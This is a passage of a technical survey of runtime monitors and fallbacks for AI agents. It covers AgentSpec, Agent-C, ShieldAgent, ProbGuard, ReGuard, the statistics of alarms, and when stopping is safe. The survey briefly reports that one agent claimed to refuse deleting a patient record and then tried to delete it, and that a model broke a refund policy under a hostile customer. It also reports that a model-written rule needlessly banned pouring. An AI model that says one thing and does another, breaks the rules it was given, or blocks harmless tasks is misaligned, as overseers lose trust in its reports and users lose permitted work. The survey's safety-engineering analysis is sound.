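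They also concede that three checks in a row take time, so they limit the proposal to agents whose planning takes longer than the checks. They acknowledge that a layer could meet its contract by blocking everything. They cite the VeriGuard system, which stopped nearly all attacks without making the agent much less useful, but they know of no theory that covers the trade-off between safety and usefulness within their framework.

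### Estimating the probabilities

About 300 independent runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that a layer holds with probability at least 0.99. A single run of 300 steps can't replace them, because each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it. The layers may also depend on each other. If several use the same language model, one misunderstanding could make them all fail.

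The uncertainties also add up. If each of the three estimates has a 5% chance of being too high, we can have only 85% confidence in the combined floor. Developers also have to collect new runs and redo the estimates whenever they update the model. Bensalem and colleagues review statistical methods that tolerate some dependence between observations, but find none that handles all of these problems together. They describe their bounds as a target for certification, not as certificates usable today.

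The probabilities also depend on who provides the inputs. For the operational layer, Bensalem and colleagues cite a study in which language models missed about 12% of direct requests outside their domain, and about 71% when someone had deliberately disguised them. The 0.90 that Bensalem and colleagues use for this layer assumes a purpose-built checker and no attacker. A checker that failed 71% of the time would reduce the care robot's floor from 0.77 to 0.16.

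### Domains where people can write the envelope

An envelope can include a task's purpose if someone turns that purpose into things a monitor can measure. Tsai and Hariri (2026) did this for simulated highway driving in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*. A car can avoid every collision and still fail its mission by missing a checkpoint, entering a restricted zone or running out of fuel. Their monitor tracks these as well as the usual distances. It predicts several steps ahead and rejects any command that would endanger the car or make the mission impossible. When it rejects a command, the fallback slows the car and keeps it in lane.

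Tsai and Hariri tested each method in 108 runs with a planner that gave faulty commands. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and the car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. With the mission-level monitor, it completed 73%, and the share of runs that violated a restricted zone fell from 31% to 15%. Success rose from 52% with a one-step prediction to 72% with four steps, but was barely higher with eight. They also examined 30 failed runs and found that the fallback had intervened in all of them but had not been able to save the mission.

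The planner's faults were exactly the kinds the monitor checked for, so the experiment shows how useful an envelope can be when someone has already written down the whole mission. For a language-model agent, writing down the whole mission is the hard part.

Industrial plants are another favourable case, because engineers have already written much of the envelope for human operators. *ADMITBench* uses this to judge a language model's advice during a fault. The model has to submit its proposed action as a structured record, along with its diagnosis, its evidence and a way to recover. The record must then pass five tests:

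- It is complete and consistent with the plant's safety case.
- The evidence is valid and up to date.
- The model has understood the hazard well enough to justify the action.
- The action follows procedure and is within the model's authority.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

A record that fails any of these is ineligible. For example, a model might correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor but still fail because it recommends an action that relies on a suspect flow reading. A model that can't identify the fault may still pass if it recommends that the operators hold, verify or escalate.

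The benchmark gives the model one of three levels of authority: to advise only, to propose limited corrections for a person to approve, or to propose actions within a predefined operating range. This authority can shrink during an episode if the evidence gets worse, but the model can't expand it by arguing that the situation demands more. In one distillation column test case, the correct response is to escalate because the model has no authority to act.

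All of this depends on the profile that engineers write for each plant. If the profile omits a procedure or gives a wrong safety limit, the verdict can be wrong too. The first release covers only the reactor and the column, and both profiles came from the same project. Its developers plan to test whether they can add a more complicated chemical process without changing the evaluator.

Office work can have a written envelope too if the job is narrow enough. The envelope in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) includes the agent's permitted actions, the subjects it may reason about, properties that must always hold and the regulations that apply. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues propose a similar format for banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), but they have not yet tried it on real deployments. They sort actions into twelve classes, from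 reading data to creating other agents, mainly by how hard the actions are to reverse.

In one of their examples, a coding agent works on a bank's internal software. It may read code, run tests and propose changes, but it may not merge them, deploy anything or read secrets. The claim that the agent is reliable expires after a month, or sooner if the model, its tools or its controls change significantly. The claim covers only this use, so the same agent would need a new assessment before it worked on software that customers use.

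Lists of permitted actions can miss dangerous combinations. Hsu and colleagues give an example in which one agent retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it. None of them could do all of this alone, so tests have to cover the three as a single system.

### General computer use

An envelope is much harder to write for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer. Some banks now have platforms where employees build their own agents, with tools that can differ from one session to the next. Hsu and colleagues call the domain of such a platform "open by construction", and think a single reliability claim about the whole platform would be too broad to mean anything. They suggest claiming instead that the platform's software enforces a maximum level of autonomy, makes certain actions unavailable and keeps each session away from data it is not authorized to access.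 A single session that exceeded these limits would disprove the claim.

Limits like these usefully restrict the damage an agent can do, but they are not a validated envelope because they provide no evidence that the agent behaves acceptably within them. An agent with permission to email colleagues could stay within every limit and still send a confidential salary list to the wrong colleague. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their platform claim covers only containment, not the quality of any agent's work.

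Even when someone can state the right property, a monitor may not be able to check it in time. Zheng and colleagues note that some properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour, and that others take too long to evaluate at runtime. The user's intent is a hidden state. The monitor has to rely on what it can observe, such as a file's owner, a message's recipient or a payment's size. Designers may reduce these observations to a few yes-or-no facts, a technique called predicate abstraction.

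## How can a monitor tell in time that an agent is leaving the envelope?

An alarm is useful only if the fallback still has time to prevent the failure. The simplest monitors for agents check each tool call just before the host executes it. Monitors that consider later steps check whether the agent could still finish without breaking a rule, or estimate how likely it is to fail later.

### Checking the next action

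Suppose a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son. The agent might send it to another Bob, such as a new colleague. Wang, Poskitt and Sun, in *AgentSpec* (March 2025), introduced a small language for writing rules against mistakes like this. Their rule for bank transfers has three main lines:

```
trigger  Transfer
check    !is_to_family_member
enforce  user_inspection
```

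The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent requests a transfer, the host pauses and runs the check. If the recipient isn't a verified family member, the host shows the transfer to the user, who can approve or cancel it. Other rules can stop the agent, run a preset action or tell the model to reconsider.

Someone has to write the check as a short program, and the rule is only as reliable as that program. A program that only looked for the name "Bob" in a list of relatives would approve a transfer to the wrong Bob.

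Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent. With the rules in place, simulated household robots carried out none of the dangerous instructions, and their success rate on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. Self-driving software obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios. The third agent, which writes and runs code, received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these. The researchers put the detection rate at over 90% because most of the other 89 programs didn't contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. They also inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them, about one in six, to be harmless.

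These checks took about three milliseconds, while an average run of the coding agent took 25 seconds. However, the tests covered only the kinds of risk the rules were written for. Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, were less reliable. One banned pouring, so the robot couldn't water a houseplant. Another didn't prohibit putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. The driving rules o1 wrote prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios.

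### Checking what can still follow

Some actions are acceptable only after others. An agent that releases software, for example, must get approval before it deploys anything. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the sequence of actions. In one of its examples, a customer asks an online shop's agent to return a camera and gives an order number. Before the agent opens the order, it must have used an email address to find the customer's account, and that account must be the one that placed the order.

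The host keeps a list of every call and its result. When the model proposes another call, Agent-C provisionally adds it to the list and translates the list and the rules into a logical formula. A solver, a program that searches for ways to make a formula true, then checks whether any continuation of the list would satisfy all the rules. If none would, Agent-C rejects the call and the model tries again. For example, Agent-C would reject a call to open the order before the agent had identified the customer, because no later call could correct the violation.

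This resembles the Simplex test of whether a state is recoverable, but is weaker. Suppose a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens. Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent could close it later. The solver doesn't check that the agent will try to close it, or that the attempt would succeed. Simplex would require a fallback that could definitely close the file. Kamath and colleagues' theorem about whole runs covers only runs that end with no required steps outstanding. If an agent tries to finish too early, Agent-C ends the run with an error.

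Tests of Agent-C simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. No agent using Agent-C broke a rule, even in 34 tests where the customer tried to make it do so. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules in 93% of ordinary shop tasks and 70% of ordinary airline tasks, but in only 24% of the shop tests with a hostile customer. In one of those hostile tests, it tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account, although its instructions forbade this.

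The researchers also wrote the shop's policy as AgentSpec rules and tried both systems with a smaller model. With AgentSpec, the model followed the policy in 84% of ordinary shop tasks. One reason they give is that AgentSpec rules can't refer to the records that tools hold, such as who placed an order.

The perfect score follows from the proof and covers only the written rules. The proof also assumes that nothing else changes the shop's records while the agent works. Agent-C didn't make the agents less useful overall. The share of shop tasks that Sonnet completed without breaking a rule rose from 77% to 80%. But on airline tasks it was still only 44%, so an agent can follow every rule and still fail to do what the customer wanted.

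### Extracting rules from policy documents

Most organisations write their policies in ordinary prose. Chen, Kang and Li, in *ShieldAgent* (March 2025), used a language model to turn such documents into rules that software can check. The model finds each policy, translates it into logic, splits up vague rules and merges duplicates. The handbook of the software company GitLab, for example, forbids users to delete confidential information without authorisation. This becomes:

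(the data is confidential AND the user is not authorised) → do not delete the data

When an agent tries to delete something, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules about deletion. It then searches the record of the run and calls other models to determine whether the data is confidential and whether the user is authorised. Extracted rules may be inaccurate or vary in importance, so each has a weight learned from examples.

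ShieldAgent uses the weights to compare acting with not acting. It gives each option a score of *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies, then converts the two scores into probabilities. Suppose only the deletion rule is relevant, and its weight is 2. If the data is confidential and the user is not authorised, deleting it scores e⁰, or 1, and leaving it alone scores e², or about 7.4, which gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88. ShieldAgent allows an action only if its probability minus that of not acting reaches a chosen threshold. Here the difference is −0.76, so a threshold of zero would block the deletion. If the user were authorised, both options would satisfy the rule, the difference would be zero, and the deletion could go ahead.

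Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on 3,110 recorded runs, half of them unsafe, from six websites. It identified 90.1% of the violated rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe runs. It took over 30 seconds for each run, which is acceptable if the agent can wait. When ShieldAgent reviewed a working agent's actions step by step, the share of completed GitLab tasks that complied with policy rose from 23% to 51%.

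Rules can also come from past failures. *SkillSentry* (Lu, Huang et al., 2026) describes a monitor that follows an agent through a written procedure and stores the actions that preceded failures in earlier runs. In one failed run, for example, an agent analysed quarterly economic data with a setting meant for annual data. If the agent skips a step or requests one of the stored actions, the monitor prompts it to plan again. The monitor raised the average success rate of two coding agents by 24.1% across 15 kinds of task. It is designed to improve reliability, and many of the mistakes it looks for break no safety rule.

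### Estimating the chance of staying safe

A series of acceptable actions can also add up to a dangerous situation. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that is cooking dinner when someone asks it to fetch a parcel. The robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and going to the front door are each acceptable, but if the monitor waits until ten minutes have passed, the robot has already broken the rule.

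ProbGuard instead estimates the probability that the robot will stay safe. This takes five steps:

1. *Choose some yes-or-no questions, called predicates.* For the stove, these are whether it is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the robot has been away for ten minutes or more.
2. *Turn recorded runs into sequences of states.* Each possible combination of answers is a state. One state is that the stove is on and the robot has been away for less than ten minutes. The designers leave out impossible combinations.
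3. *Count how often each state follows another.* In the paper's example, the robot is in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of these the next state is that the stove is on. The estimated probability of this transition is therefore 31/184, or about 17%. The full method also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that those missing from the recordings don't get a probability of zero.
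4. *Calculate the probability of staying safe from each state.* The transition probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which what happens next depends only on the present state. Software can use the chain to calculate how likely the robot is never to reach the unsafe state.
5. *Intervene when this probability falls below a threshold.* While the robot works, the monitor only has to identify its current state and look up the answer.

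A simplified version with invented figures shows how the calculation works. Suppose that when the robot is in the kitchen with the stove on, it turns the stove off and finishes 80% of the time and leaves 20% of the time. Once it has left, it returns in time 70% of the time and stays away too long 30% of the time. Let k be the probability of staying safe from the kitchen, and a the probability once the robot has left. Then

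k = 0.8 + 0.2a

a = 0.7k

The solution is k = 0.93 and a = 0.65. With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor does nothing while the robot is in the kitchen but raises an alarm as soon as the robot leaves, up to ten minutes before it would break the rule.

In the paper's example, the estimate is 0.86 when the robot plans to leave, and the threshold is again 0.9. ProbGuard adds a warning to the model's prompt, containing the rule, the current state and the dangerous transition. The model can then have the robot turn off the stove before it leaves. ProbGuard can also halt the robot or ask a person for help.

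The probability of staying safe throughout a task falls as the task gets longer. If the robot in the simplified example cooked ten meals in a row, the probability would be 0.93 to the tenth power, or about 0.48. The monitor would raise an alarm at the start, even though no single meal would be more dangerous. For long tasks, the monitor should therefore estimate the probability of staying safe within a time limit, which ProbGuard allows.

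A Simplex monitor checks whether the fallback could still prevent a failure, while ProbGuard estimates whether the agent is likely to avoid one without help. The results can be very different. A robot might be 95% likely to return to the kitchen but already too far away for anyone to intervene if it doesn't. Another might be almost certain to get into trouble that a person could still easily prevent an hour later. An early warning makes the fallback more likely to work, but ProbGuard doesn't check that it will.

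### Tests in driving and housework

The ProbGuard researchers tested the method on Apollo, self-driving software that combines neural networks with ordinary code and doesn't use a language model. Some traffic laws set deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. For these, the researchers added a countdown to the state and treated running out of time as reaching the unsafe state.

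With a threshold of 0.3, ProbGuard gave a warning in all seven scenarios in which the car broke a law or crashed, and it raised no false alarms on separate safe runs. The warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. The shortest was much shorter than the tenth of a second that ProbGuard takes for each check. Three of the warnings came less than a second ahead, while a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² takes four seconds to stop.

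Stricter thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. The false alarm rate was 75% at a threshold of 0.5 and 100% at 0.7. Warnings came up to 38.66 seconds before one collision, but only at the 0.7 threshold, so this result has little practical value because an alarm that is always raised can't distinguish safe behavior from unsafe behavior.

The household tests used a simulated robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers tried halting the robot at several thresholds and also tried re-prompting it, which means adding a warning and letting it continue.

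| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Re-prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |

Re-prompting cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of the original completion rate. It was safer and more productive than halting at a threshold of 0.5. Halting at 0.9 cut unsafe behaviour by 93.60%, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. But re-prompting leaves the same unverified model in control of the robot, and about one run in seven was still unsafe. The Markov chain also comes from runs without warnings, so it may not describe how the robot behaves after a warning.

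### What the statistical guarantee assumes

ProbGuard has a *probably approximately correct* guarantee. With enough recorded runs, its estimate of the probability of staying safe is very likely to be close to the true value. For the household robot, the researchers calculate that a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the true value requires between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. They used 30 runs, so the guarantee doesn't apply to the test results, which show only how the monitor performed in those simulations.

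For driving, the full guarantee would need an impractical number of runs because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, and some transitions have a probability below 1 in 100,000. A weaker guarantee needs only 185 to 1,016 runs, but it assumes that a transition missing from the recordings never happens, and 1,000 runs could miss a rare accident.

An error of 0.1 is also large when the danger is serious. If the estimated probability of staying safe is 0.95, the true probability could be as low as 0.85, and a monitor set to raise an alarm below 0.9 would fail to raise one.

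The guarantee also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. This assumption can easily fail, as in the stove example, where the robot is in the same state whether it has been away for one minute or nine. Someone could add a question about whether it has been away for five minutes, but each new question can double the number of states, and more states need more recordings. The researchers acknowledge that if the states leave out something important, the estimates can be wrong however many runs there are. For an office agent, the important information may be the meaning of an email, which is hard to reduce to a few questions.

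### When does an alarm justify switching?

Switching to a fallback can also do harm by losing work, causing delay or leaving a task half-finished. The monitor should therefore hand over control only if, given the alarm, the expected harm of continuing is greater than that of switching.

Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, H the harm if the agent continues and the danger is real, and F the cost of using the fallback. Let r be the probability that the fallback prevents the harm if it takes over now. Continuing has an expected harm of pH. Switching has an expected harm of F + p(1 − r)H, because the fallback sometimes fails. Switching is better when

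prH > F

To estimate p, we need to know how common dangerous actions are. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 90% of dangerous actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| No alarm | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, or about 8%. If the fallback always works, switching is worthwhile when the harm it prevents is more than about 12 times the loss it causes. Asking a person to spend two minutes checking a database deletion easily meets this condition, but abandoning a day's work because one file might be in the wrong folder does not.

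Reducing false alarms helps more here than detecting more dangerous actions. If the monitor detected 99% of dangerous actions, only 9% of its alarms would be real. If it instead flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, 47% of its alarms would be real. False alarms also accumulate over a long task. An agent that takes 200 harmless actions, each with an independent 1% chance of an alarm, has an 87% chance of triggering at least one, so it would rarely finish if every alarm halted it.

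For the same reason, results from a balanced benchmark can be misleading. Half of ShieldAgent's test runs were unsafe, and it wrongly flagged 4.8% of the safe ones. If it also caught 90% of the unsafe runs, about 95% of its alarms in the test were real. With the same error rates but only one unsafe run in 1,000, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. The monitor in the table would do better with an agent that reads text from strangers, if 1 action in 20 were dangerous: 83% of its alarms would be real. Designers could reasonably respond to the same alarm differently depending on how common unsafe behavior is.

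The absence of an alarm doesn't show that an action is safe either. In the table, about 1 in 9,900 actions without an alarm is dangerous. If an action could do more than 9,900 times as much harm as a short delay, the host should ask for approval even without an alarm. Releasing software to millions of customers might do that much harm.

Timing matters because the evidence of danger usually becomes clearer as an agent gets closer to failure, but the fallback has less chance of preventing it. The probability that an alarm is real, p, therefore rises while the probability that the fallback would then work, r, falls. Suppose an early alarm is real 20% of the time and the fallback would then work 95% of the time, so pr is 0.19. A later alarm might be real 60% of the time, but the fallback would then work only 20% of the time, so pr is 0.12. The early alarm is better because its pr is higher, even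 though it is usually false.

The condition also helps choose ProbGuard's threshold. If ProbGuard's estimates are accurate and the fallback always works, a threshold of 0.9 is right when a failure would be ten times as bad as an unnecessary intervention. The 0.3 threshold that avoided false alarms in the driving tests would be right only if a failure were about 1.4 times as bad, and few people would rate a collision that low. At the other extreme, Simplex switches whenever an unrecoverable state is possible, however unlikely, as if the harm were infinite.

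These calculations need error rates that hold for the agent being monitored. A monitor that tends to make the same mistakes as that agent will miss a larger share of its errors than it did in tests on other agents.

### What the monitor may look at

The host records every tool call, so actions are usually the most dependable evidence, but they can still be hard to interpret. For example, the AgentSpec rules for code search a program's text for certain commands, so they could miss a program that does the same thing but is written differently.

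Outcomes are easier to judge but come later. Kamath and colleagues also tested a monitor in which a second language model compared the agent's actions with the shop's policy. This monitor let the agent open Sofia Li's order and reveal the contents before identifying her. Detecting the leak afterwards could prevent further leaks but not undo the first. The outcome of one action can still help a monitor judge the next. Agent-C, for example, checks that the customer lookup succeeded, not just that the agent tried it.

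An agent's statements about what it will do are weaker evidence. Yu and colleagues asked agents to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In one run, the agent replied that this would be unethical and illegal, then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. A monitor that relied on the refusal would have missed the attempt. The study used only four tasks and models that are now old, so it shows that this mismatch can happen but not how common it is today.

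The same study shows that a simple pattern of actions can suggest that an agent is stuck, even if the monitor doesn't understand the task. An agent that had to calculate an average profit got the right answer and then repeated the calculation until it ran out of turns. Yu and colleagues count three identical calls in a row as a sign that an agent is stuck.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. This could give the earliest warning, because a plan to leave the kitchen may appear there before the robot moves. However, the agent that refused to delete the patient's record shows that what a model writes may not match what it does. A monitor can still raise an alarm when the reasoning contains a dangerous plan, but it should not cancel an alarm about an action just because the reasoning looks harmless. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK AI Security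 Institute, examines how well today's oversight would withstand advances in AI capability, and how it could degrade.

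## Is stopping a safe fallback?

When a monitor raises an alarm, the simplest response is to refuse the action or stop the agent. For a chatbot this is nearly always safe. If a filter blocks an answer, the user goes without it, but nothing else changes. But an agent may be partway through a task when the alarm comes, so the result of stopping depends on what it has already started.

A fallback should bring a system into a state where it can remain safely. Stopping does this only if nothing goes wrong when the agent takes no further action, which isn't true in these cases:

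- *A moving car.* If the agent that steers a car stops sending commands, the car keeps moving.
- *A half-finished database migration.* An agent is moving a company's customers from an old database to a new one. The sign-up page already writes to the new database, but the billing system still reads the old one. If the host stops the agent here, new customers never get a bill.
- *A payment without its order.* An agent pays a supplier and then has to submit the matching order. If the host stops it between the two steps, the money is gone and no goods are coming.

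Stopping the migration or the payment would have been safe before the first step or after the last. A monitor that checks each call separately can easily miss this. It might approve the payment and then block the order because the delivery address looks suspicious, which would cause the failure it should prevent. The host could avoid this by checking both calls before it executes either.

Stopping is still often the right choice. If an agent is deleting a company's files, an untidy halt is much better than letting it finish. But when the fallback is a stop, the loss from using it (F in the earlier condition for switching) depends on when the agent stops. It may be close to zero between tasks and very large in the middle of one. Even a harmless stop loses work, as ProbGuard's halting mode did in the household tests.

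### How engineers stop dangerous machines

Designers of automated vehicles use the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a car should reach when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The condition lowers the risk of a crash but doesn't remove it. If a car stops in a motorway lane, a lorry may hit it from behind. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually better, but it takes longer and needs working steering and sensors. The best available stop therefore depends on where the car is and what has failed.

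The fallback manoeuvre can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits to operate driverless taxis.

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, compares this kind of problem across several industries and distinguishes four kinds of stop:

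- A *simple* stop, such as the red button on an escalator, is one that anyone can use and that is generally safe.
- A *sequenced* stop, as in a chemical plant, has to follow a set order because an abrupt halt is itself dangerous.
- A *networked* stop, as on a railway, affects other machines that share the same system.
- A *distributed* stop is what an AI agent needs, because its work is spread across models, tools, cloud services and companies.

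Even an escalator can injure people if it stops too suddenly, so for ordinary halts engineers use a "glide stop", which slows the steps gradually. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and cutting it after a controlled stop.

In a chemical plant, material may be under pressure, very hot or in the middle of a reaction. Cutting the power or closing a valve at the wrong moment can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. Engineers therefore design the shutdown in advance, with several layers of protection. Operators respond to alarms, and if a reading crosses a set threshold, an automatic system of sensors, logic and valves brings the plant to a defined safe state. Relief valves and physical containment deal with failures that the other layers miss. In a common design, losing power or a signal also moves the plant towards the safe state.

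The database migration could have a similar shutdown sequence. The host might pause new sign-ups, let the agent finish the current batch of records, point the sign-up page and the billing system at the same database, and only then stop the agent. Someone would have to write and test this sequence before the migration began, and it would work only for that migration, whereas a plant's operators can use the same shutdown procedure for years.

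A stationary train is a danger to the one behind it. In 1898, the Metropolitan Railway's rule book required the guard of a stopped train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. A following train would set them off, warning its driver to stop. On current trains, a passenger alarm used between stations alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes, so the driver can carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely. Similarly, other software may depend on an AI agent's output, and it may continue with missing or outdated information if nothing notifies it that the agent has stopped.

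A machine can also stop safely and become dangerous later. In July 2013, a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil was parked on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. The engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on its air brakes. A fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With no locomotive running, the air brakes lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people. Regulators responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

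Some agents keep a system steady in much the same way as that locomotive. For example, an agent might add servers to a website whenever traffic rises. If the host stopped the agent, the website would be fine at first but could fail an hour later when more visitors arrived.

### Recovering instead of refusing

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that guardrails for language models can detect danger but can't get a system out of it. In their example, a car is approaching an obstacle at high speed, and an agent causes a crash by refusing to steer. Their alternative, ReGuard, replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It is a safety filter in the control engineering sense, except that it takes text as input instead of sensor measurements.

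ReGuard defines failure by what happens in the world, not by what the agent writes. A *margin function*, ℓ(s), measures how far the world's state, s, is from failure. It is positive when the world is safe and negative when it has failed. Suppose a shopping assistant must keep the user's bank balance above $2,000, the user's monthly living costs. If the balance is $3,000, the margin is $1,000.

The margin covers only the present. To find out whether failure is still avoidable, Pandya and colleagues use a *safety value function*:

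V(z) = max over π of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

Here z is the model's internal representation of what it has read and done so far, and π is a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy has a smallest margin that would ever occur if the agent followed it, and V(z) is the largest of these. If V(z) is zero or more, at least one policy avoids failure forever, and the states where this holds make up the viability kernel. If V(z) is negative, failure is unavoidable.

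One of the shopping tests shows how this differs from checking the next action. An agent has a budget of $50 and a cart of seven items, costing $14.47, $16.99, $23.95, $34.00, $68.50, $101.99 and $209.99. It can remove five items before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts as success or failure here, so the value is $50 minus the lowest final total the agent could still reach. An unguarded agent, Llama-3.1-8B, made these choices:

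| Item removed | Cart total | Lowest final total still possible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | $469.89 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | $18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The agent lost on its third move, when it used up a removal on the cheapest item and could no longer get below $50.99. Nothing looked wrong at the time, because the cart got cheaper at every step. If the order goes through when the time runs out, stopping the agent at any stage would have left the user with a bill of more than $100.

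### How ReGuard learns to recover

ReGuard uses one trained model as both monitor and fallback. The model estimates Q(z, a), the smallest margin that would occur if the agent took action a and the fallback then did as well as it could. If Q is above zero for the agent's proposed action, the host executes that action. Otherwise, ReGuard substitutes an action chosen to maximize Q.

Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to make these estimates by trial and error in a simulator. During training, they updated each estimate towards

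(1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)}

where s′ and z′ are the next state and its representation, a′ is the next action, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 1, the target is roughly the smaller of two things: the margin after this action, and the smallest margin that would follow if the fallback then played its best move. Information about a crash therefore spreads backwards through the estimates, from the step just before it to the earlier steps that made it unavoidable. The (1 − γ) term is there because the training might not settle on an answer without it.

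The main test was a driving simulation in which a car moved at constant speed past obstacles towards a goal. At each step, the model read a text description of the car's position, its heading, and its distances from the obstacles and the road's edges, then chose to steer left, steer right or go straight. The researchers first let each system steer for the whole trip.

| System | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
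|---|---|---|
| Privileged version, which receives the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Short-sighted policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard came fairly close to the privileged version, so the text contained most of the information it needed. The comparison with GPT-5 is less informative because ReGuard had trained in this simulator, while GPT-5 had only a prompt and little time to reason. Newer models may also do much better. The result shows that a very small model can learn to recover from danger with practice.

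### Why a stop-only guard seemed safest

The researchers then used ReGuard as intended. Other language models drove, and ReGuard intervened only when its monitor raised an alarm. They compared it with Llama Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe text, which they had retrained to recognise actions that would cause an immediate crash. The retrained Llama Guard's only fallback was to stop.

The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate, but the agents it guarded reached the goal no more often than they did without it. If an agent reaches the goal in 40 trips out of 100 and crashes in the other 60, a guard that ends those 60 trips just before the crash would record no crashes, but the agent would still complete only 40 trips. Pandya and colleagues say the guard got to "cheat", because they ended the simulation whenever it intervened. In reality, the car would still be moving towards the obstacle.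 ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three agents tested, although it had trained with only the smallest of them.

The simulated car had no brakes, so the test ruled out stopping. A real car can often brake, and a good stop would then be a reasonable fallback. The test still shows how misleading a failure rate can be when it counts every halt as safe. Tests of agents that use software can have the same problem. An evaluation that ends when the host blocks an action doesn't measure what happens to the half-finished task.

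Pairing the stop-only guard's monitor with a good fallback policy did not substantially raise the success rate, even though that policy had reached the goal in 81.9% of trips when it steered the whole way. The monitor had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, so it often raised the alarm too late for the fallback to steer away.

Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can turn by at most one radian per second, so its turning radius is 10 metres. A barrier across the road extends 2 metres to either side of the car's path. Even a very narrow car has to start turning at least 6 metres away to get round it. If the car covers 1 metre per step, a monitor that looks one step ahead raises the alarm 1 metre from the barrier, when no fallback can prevent the crash. In the shopping example, such a monitor would have raised the alarm just before checkout, when the agent had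 no removals left.

This is why it makes sense to train the monitor and the fallback together, so that the monitor learns to switch while its own fallback still has time to act. ReGuard learned this imperfectly. It approved 99% of the actions its fallback could recover from, but flagged only 56% of the actions its fallback could not recover from. By contrast, it was almost always right about whether the best possible driver could still avoid a crash.

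The monitor had, in effect, learned the viability kernel instead of the smaller recoverable set of its own fallback. The Simplex proof depends on the smaller set, because the fallback, not a better driver, has to save the car. ReGuard wrongly flagged only about 1% of the actions from which the best driver could have recovered. A designer who cared more about crashes than interruptions would probably want a more cautious monitor.

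### How far the results extend

In a third set of tests, ReGuard could only give advice, and another language model played the human driver. ReGuard's advice raised the share of trips in which the simulated driver reached the goal from 44.9% to 64.2%. When the driver listened only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the direction the car should turn, so the test measured only whether it could phrase the advice persuasively.

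The shopping results are much weaker evidence than the driving results because they cover only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven of them, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The unguarded Llama models succeeded with four or five, so ReGuard's improvement over them is two or three carts.

Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and that many kinds of agent don't have one. ReGuard learned to drive by crashing many times in simulation. To learn how to recover from a failed database migration, it would need a realistic copy of the databases and every program that uses them. If the copy left out the billing system, ReGuard could learn a recovery that loses the bills. The method also assumes one fixed definition of failure, so ReGuard would need more training if the user changed the rules. ReGuard also has no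 proof like the one for Simplex, and it failed in almost one trip in five.

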